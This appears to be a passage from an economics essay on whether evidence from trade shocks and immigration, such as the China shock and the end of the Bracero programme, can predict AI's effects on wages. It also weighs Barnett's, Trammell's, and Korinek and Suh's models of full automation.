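In this example, AI eliminates more than five times as many jobs in the average zone as Chinese imports did, but the measurable gap between zones is about a fifth as large. A new car plant or a bad harvest could easily hide a gap of half a point. The average zone has nearly as many workers exposed to AI as the worst-hit zones had exposed to Chinese imports. But exposed workers don't necessarily lose their jobs, and the true loss per exposed worker could be much smaller for AI, or zero.

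Exposure may be less even than the ratio of 1.2 suggests. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job-search site's research arm, finds that the most exposed American cities are centres of technology and knowledge work, while cities that rely on hands-on work are less exposed. But Indeed's figures, like the county scores in Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, measure exposure to AI, not use of it.

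Data on AI use are improving. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, have produced the first nationally consistent estimates of AI use for American counties, based on the company's anonymised records of people using the main AI services. If use varies more between counties than exposure does, economists will have more to compare. But small counties have few users, so the researchers estimated their figures partly from neighbouring counties, state averages and population characteristics. This smooths out the differences between neighbours that researchers would want for a comparison like the one on the Czech border.

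AI's even spread also makes it harder for workers to escape its effects by moving. Someone in Miami who lost out to the Mariel refugees could look for work in Atlanta, where few of them had gone, but a Miami translator who loses work to AI will find that clients in Atlanta have the same software. Moving to a city with more hands-on work would help only if the translator also changed occupation. This helps researchers somewhat, because less of a local loss would spread to other regions if people had less reason to move.

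### Workers who did not recover from the China shock

In many manufacturing towns of the Midwest and South, workers who lost factory jobs did not move or find other work nearby as economists had expected, and some stopped looking. According to the Economic Innovation Group, low-paid workers in the most exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their initial pay over the next 16 years, compared with similar workers elsewhere, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing.

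An old shock can bias a regional study in either direction. Jaeger and colleagues assume that wages recover after a shock, so the recovery from an old shock hides some of the harm done by a new one. If a town is still declining because of an old shock, the decline adds to the apparent harm instead. Huang finds losses from AI in areas with many manufacturing workers, some of whom had already been through the China shock. Huang adjusted for import competition and found that a zone's AI exposure did not predict its job losses between 1980 and 2010. Those checks make it less likely that an old shock explains the losses. But as Jaeger and colleagues point out, a test of earlier trends can miss overlapping shocks, because the effects of a new shock and the recovery from an old one may cancel out.

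The Economic Innovation Group argues that AI will do less lasting damage than the China shock, because the workers exposed to AI are better educated and better paid, and live all over the country. In the broadest group of AI-exposed workers, 18 per cent have an advanced degree, compared with 6 per cent of the workers most exposed to Chinese imports. Educated workers have usually found new jobs more easily after shocks, including the Great Recession.

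The averages don't show how many exposed workers have less education. The broadest AI group includes 27 per cent of workers, and 17 per cent of that group have no more than a high school diploma. They make up about 4.6 per cent of the whole workforce, nearly as large a share as the entire group most exposed to Chinese imports. Many of the less educated workers in the AI group may be clerks with few savings and little chance of moving into better-paid work.

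Educated workers may also have adapted well in the past because their skills were still scarce elsewhere. An accountant or engineer at a failing shoe factory could move to an industry that did not compete with China. AI can do some accounting in every industry, so an accountant who changes employer would still compete with it. The past success of educated workers is therefore weaker evidence about AI than about another trade shock.

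AI resembles the China shock in two other ways. Chinese imports kept growing for well over a decade, so towns faced new losses before they had adjusted to the old ones. The workers who made the goods spent their wages in China, as the Czech commuters spent theirs at home, so American shops gained no customers from them. But cheaper goods left American buyers with more to spend, as cheaper services from AI would.

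The even spread of AI is the strongest reason to expect a different outcome. A town where a tenth of the workers lose their jobs also loses customers for its shops, and a central bank cannot cut interest rates for one town. If AI caused job losses across the country, lower rates could help everywhere, although they would not make employers hire people for tasks that software does more cheaply. The Economic Innovation Group accepts that its comparison would fail if AI quickly displaced most of the exposed workers. It thinks this unlikely, partly because companies would first have to build many more data centres.

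Estimates of the jobs lost to the China shock range from one to two million. Americans lose about 30 million jobs to layoffs and closures in an ordinary year, so a loss of that size spread evenly across the country would be hard to see in any region's figures. Most of the people affected would also find another job more easily than workers did in towns where the main factory had closed.

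## The end of the Bracero programme and the limits of extrapolation

Most immigration studies measure what happens when workers arrive, but the end of the Bracero programme lets economists study what happens when they are shut out. Under agreements with Mexico dating from 1942, American growers had hired Mexican labourers, known as braceros, for seasons of six weeks to six months. President Kennedy thought the programme clearly harmed American farm workers, and a Berkeley sociologist testified to Congress against extending it. Kennedy's administration began to restrict the programme, and Lyndon Johnson's ended it in December 1964, shutting out almost half a million farm workers. The aim was to raise Americans' pay and give them more work.

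### Farm wages after 1964

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, searched government archives for the number of braceros who had worked in each state. In 1955 braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in six states, including California and Texas. Another 17 states had a smaller share, and 23 had none. If removing workers raised pay, wages should have grown fastest in those six states after the programme ended.

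According to *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, real farm wages rose by about 14 per cent between 1964 and 1969 both in the states that had relied most on braceros and in the 17 that had relied on them less, and by about 21 per cent in the states without braceros.

For a state where braceros had been 30 per cent of seasonal workers, a model that assumes farm methods don't change predicts that ending the programme would raise wages by about 12 per cent if capital stayed fixed and 3 per cent if it adjusted. Clemens and colleagues' estimate, scaled to such a state, is that wages fell by 2.5 per cent. The margin of error runs from a fall of 6 per cent to a rise of just over 1 per cent, which excludes both predictions. They also found no detectable rise in the number of Americans in seasonal farm work, but that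 estimate is much less precise and does not rule out an increase of a fifth.

Growers probably did not replace the braceros with Mexicans who had no permit, since more than 99.5 per cent of the braceros who came in 1963 and 1964 registered as having gone home, and arrests at the border did not rise much in the next few years. Growers probably still needed the programme when it lapsed, since politicians from the states that used it most supported it to the end.

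Instead, many growers bought machines. Tomato harvesters had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what each worker could pick, but few growers had adopted them. California's growers adopted them as soon as the braceros left, while Ohio's, who had employed almost no braceros, did not. Tomato and cotton production in the bracero states dipped only briefly. For most other crops that relied on braceros, such as asparagus, lettuce and celery, no comparable machine existed. Clemens and colleagues examined six such crops, and production of five fell sharply in the bracero states relative to other states and stayed down. Their evidence on machines is more limited than their evidence on wages, because they had yearly figures on tomato harvesters for only two states.

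### When growers can choose between two methods

A made-up example shows how wages can stay the same when workers leave. A valley has 100 tomato fields, and picking one takes four workers for the season by hand, or two with a machine that rents for $1,000. The machine saves two wages, so the methods cost the same when the season's wage is $500. At a higher wage every grower would want a machine, and at a lower one nobody would. If workers leave, the wage therefore stays at $500 as long as the valley still uses both methods.

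| Workers in the valley | Fields picked by hand | Fields picked by machine | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 90 | Above $500, with 10 fields unplanted |
| 210 | 5 | 95 | $500 |
| 300 | 50 | 50 | $500 |
| 390 | 95 | 5 | $500 |
| 450 | 100 | 0 | Below $500, with 50 workers not needed |

If the valley starts with 300 workers and the government sends 90 home, growers rent 45 more machines and pay the remaining 210 workers the same wage as before. If it sends 120 home, the valley has too few workers even with a machine in every field, and the wage rises until some growers give up planting. Clemens and colleagues use a more general version of this model, in which production of crops without a suitable machine falls in the same way.

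Ethan Lewis, one of the three, had already studied the same choice in factories in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique* (2005). The paper used government surveys from 1988 and 1993, each covering about 10,000 plants, that asked about 17 technologies such as robots and automated inspection. In cities where the number of high school dropouts grew faster relative to other workers, plants added these technologies more slowly, and some stopped using ones they already had. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio of dropouts to other workers reduced the number of technologies at a typical worker's plant by about 0.5, from an average of six.

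Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, found that plants in cities that received many low-skilled immigrants adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output than plants elsewhere, although their initial plans to adopt it had been similar. The similar plans are evidence that these cities would not have automated less without the immigration.

Wages in those cities still changed, unlike in the valley. Lewis (2012) notes in *Immigration and Production Technology* that the relative pay of less-skilled workers responded to their numbers, which rules out the simplest version of the two-method model. In a standard simulation, a 10 per cent increase in the number of workers of one skill type relative to the other lowers their relative pay by 10 per cent. If machines replace low-skilled workers more easily than skilled ones, and firms can adjust how many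 machines they use, the fall is about 6 per cent. Firms' choice of method therefore seems to reduce, but not remove, the effect of immigration on wages.

The size of the reduction depends on the technology of the time. In *People and Machines*, Lafortune, Tessada and Lewis compared American counties between 1860 and 1930 and found that around 1890 factory machinery began to complement skilled workers much more than unskilled ones. Their simulations suggest that this change let the country absorb a huge wave of less-skilled immigrants with only a modest fall in their relative wages, and that the fall would have been larger with the older machinery.

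### When the machines themselves change

In the valley, a change in the price of a machine affects the wage at once, while the number of workers can change a good deal without affecting it. If the rent drops from $1,000 to $800, growers will pick by hand only at a wage of $400, so pay falls by a fifth even with the same number of workers. The growers keep the savings. If they could plant more fields and sell the extra tomatoes, pay would fall less and might even rise.

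AI is more like a cheaper machine than like extra workers. Immigration has had small effects partly because firms could respond by changing their methods, but AI changes which methods are available and what they cost. California's growers also bought harvesters after the braceros had left, whereas AI takes over tasks while people still hold the jobs.

Immigration and automation can also increase at the same time, and *Intersecting Shocks* (Bennett and Johnsen, 2025) studies their combined effects on the labour market. The valley shows why these effects are hard to separate. Suppose 60 workers move there in the year that machine rents fall. Wages drop by a fifth because of the machines, but growers now have so many workers that they rent 20 machines instead of 50. An economist would see more workers, lower pay and only 20 machines, and would probably attribute the lower pay to the newcomers.

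### From 10 per cent to ten times

AI could eventually add far more labour than immigration has. The table applies the standard wage formula to much larger shocks, assuming that AI can do everything a worker does. Capital's share is one third, and λ again measures how steeply the price of capital must rise to draw in more of it. If labour grows n-fold and capital stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by n^(−1/3).

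| Total labour, people and AI | Wage if capital is fixed | Wage if capital partly responds (λ = 1) | Wage if capital keeps pace | People's wages as a share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | −3% | −2% | No change | 61% |
| Twice as much | −21% | −13% | No change | 33% |
| Ten times as much | −54% | −37% | No change | 7% |

Before the shock, wages make up 67 per cent of all income. If labour and capital both grow tenfold, output does too, and people's wages stay the same. But 93 per cent of income then goes to the owners of capital and AI.

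Economists have evidence only for shocks close to the first row of the table. The Mariel boatlift added about 7 per cent to Miami's workforce, and the Czech commuters reached about 10 per cent in the towns nearest the border. Much larger inflows are rare in this research. The braceros made up a bigger share of seasonal farm labour, but that was a single industry. AI is also still near the top of the table. If it added about 2.2 per cent to the American workforce by mid-2026, as workers' reports of time saved suggest, the formula implies that wages fell by at most 0.7 per cent.

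In the first row, the three assumptions about capital give wage changes within about 3 percentage points of each other, which is less than the margin of error in many immigration studies. By the last row they are 54 points apart. A researcher could therefore fit immigration data equally well with any of the three and still be badly wrong about AI. Similarly, the valley's wage is the same with 390 workers as with 300 but drops once there are more than 400. Lewis states that wages in his model stay the same only if the change is not too large.

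Evidence on how quickly capital catches up is mixed. Lewis reports that American capital stocks return to their trend within a few years of a shock, and cites research in which wages recovered from immigration within about two years. Studies of Israel, Germany and France found that recovery took from five years to more than a decade. In the formula, if labour grew by 10 per cent a year and capital by 5 per cent, wages would fall by about 1.5 per cent a year, which ordinary productivity growth could offset. If labour doubled every year and capital grew by 10 per cent, wages would fall by 18 per cent a year.

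### Barnett's argument about capital and land

In an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Matthew Barnett argues that something like the second case is plausible. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. Computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. AI workers could therefore multiply much faster than the factories and roads they need to be productive, which would lower the value of an extra worker and, with it, people's wages.

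Over a longer period, AI could help to build the factories and roads too, so Barnett adds land, W, which investment cannot increase:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

If labour and capital both grow n-fold and land does not, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c), where c is the share of income earned by land and other natural resources. If that share is 5 per cent, a tenfold expansion lowers wages by 11 per cent and a thousandfold expansion by 29 per cent. These figures assume that the share stays constant, but it might rise if farms and data centres compete for the same land and energy.

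Before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew until wages were barely enough to live on. If wages fell further, people died and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. Barnett argues that AI removes this floor, because AI workers need energy rather than food and could keep growing in number at wages too low for people to live on. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century, but stresses that people could still live well on dividends or government payments.

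The main counterargument is that innovation may speed up, and Barnett accepts part of it. If AI also does research, productivity may grow quickly enough to raise wages for many years. In the land example, a 12 per cent rise in productivity would offset a tenfold expansion, and a 41 per cent rise would offset a thousandfold one. Barnett replies that innovation must eventually slow down, because even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good argument about the very long run, but it has little bearing on the next 20 years, when the risk depends mostly on how quickly people can build physical capital.

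### What the new capital is for

The economist Philip Trammell argues that full automation need not lower wages, even if a robot can do a person's work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He reasons that if the economy could double its output by doubling its labour and capital, the kilowatt-hour would become very valuable, and the person's work would be worth as much as before. Adding robots would then be like adding people, with capital growing to match. For wages to fall, robots would have to crowd the economy, for example by using up land, and be very close substitutes for people. Trammell thinks this crowding is weak for now because natural resources earn a small share of income.

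In a reply, Barnett noted that the two had listed almost the same conditions for wages to fall. They differ mainly in how likely they think those conditions are.

Trammell adds another way for wages to fall, one that doesn't depend on land. Firms can invest in tools that people use or in systems that run without people, and investment shifts towards those systems as they improve. In Trammell's model, if capital's share of the output from work done by people is one third, a fourfold rise in the productivity of systems that run alone cuts the amount of tools people work with to an eighth and halves their wages. This happens however fast total capital grows. Wages would hold steady only if better tools doubled what people can do.

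This seems a more serious threat over the next few decades than a shortage of land. It also means that capital, as measured in the national accounts, could grow as fast as AI while people's wages fell. The table of wages above excludes that possibility because it assumes all capital is the same.

### Tasks that only people can do

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small, necessary tasks, which AI automates in order of difficulty. In the model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the growth of capital.

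In a simplified example of the race, each product needs one unit of each of ten tasks and sells for $1,000. There are 100 workers, and each worker or machine can do one unit of any task it is capable of.

| Tasks that machines can do | Number of machines | Products made | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 20 | $200 |
| 8 | 150 | 25 | $100 |
| 8 | 500 | 50 | $500 |
| 10 | 500 | 60 | $100 |

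In the first row, workers are the bottleneck, and one more would add a fifth of a product. When machines can do three more tasks, the remaining two need only half the workers. The other half do tasks that machines can also do, so an extra worker adds only a tenth of a product. Pay halves even though output rises. With 500 machines, workers become the bottleneck again and earn more than ever. Once machines can do all ten tasks, pay drops to $100 and stays there however many machines there are.

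Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, output and wages both grow at about the pace of the past century. If it automates everything within 20 years, or within five, growth is about ten times faster but wages collapse. In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse, then recover as capital catches up.

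Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh's calculation of where wages settle after full automation rests on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant. The $100 in the example also depends on the assumption that each worker does only one unit of a task. If better tools let each worker do two, pay would settle at $200.

Korinek and Suh suggest that even if AI could do everything, society might reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, and that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. Permanently reserving jobs in this way would undermine Barnett's argument, which assumes that AI replaces people in every task, including new ones. But people would have to keep paying for human judges despite a cheaper alternative, and the reserved jobs would have to employ a great many people.

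### Comparative advantage and the price of bread

Some economists argue that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. The principle is correct, but Barnett points out that it does not guarantee any particular wage.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or 100 translations in an hour, and a person can write one report or two translations. A translation takes the AI as long as a report but takes the person only half as long, so the person should translate and buy reports. If an hour of AI costs $1, competition pushes the price of a report or a translation down to one cent, and the person earns two cents an hour.

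Trade still helps the person, who can buy two reports with an hour's work instead of writing one. But the principle compares trading with AI only to not trading with it, and leaves out what the person earned before AI existed. If bread costs $2 a loaf because land is scarce, a person earning two cents an hour has to work 100 hours to buy one. If robots and plentiful land make bread as cheap as reports, two cents an hour could be a decent wage. Barnett's prediction of wages below subsistence therefore depends on the future prices of food, housing and energy.

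### Assumptions that immigration data can test

Immigration data can help show how quickly investors respond when an economy gains workers, at least for increases of up to about 10 per cent. They can also show whether adding people without adding land lowers wages once capital has caught up. But a region that receives many immigrants can buy food and energy elsewhere, so this evidence would understate the effect of a worldwide shortage.

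The Bracero study also offers evidence on when firms adopt technology. If employers use AI as California's growers used harvesters, mainly to replace workers they have lost, some of the jobs AI takes over will be ones they could not fill. That would make AI less harmful to workers than its abilities suggest, but it would not help people in occupations where AI becomes cheaper than human labour.

Economists can learn very little from immigration data about the assumptions on which Barnett, Trammell, and Korinek and Suh disagree most. An influx of immigrants does not change which tasks require a person, and it gives firms no reason to stop buying tools for people to use. The number of immigrants also cannot grow as quickly as the number of computer chips. To test these assumptions, economists would need data on AI itself, such as how many tasks still need a person after each new generation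 of models, and how firms divide their investment between equipment that people operate and systems that run without them.
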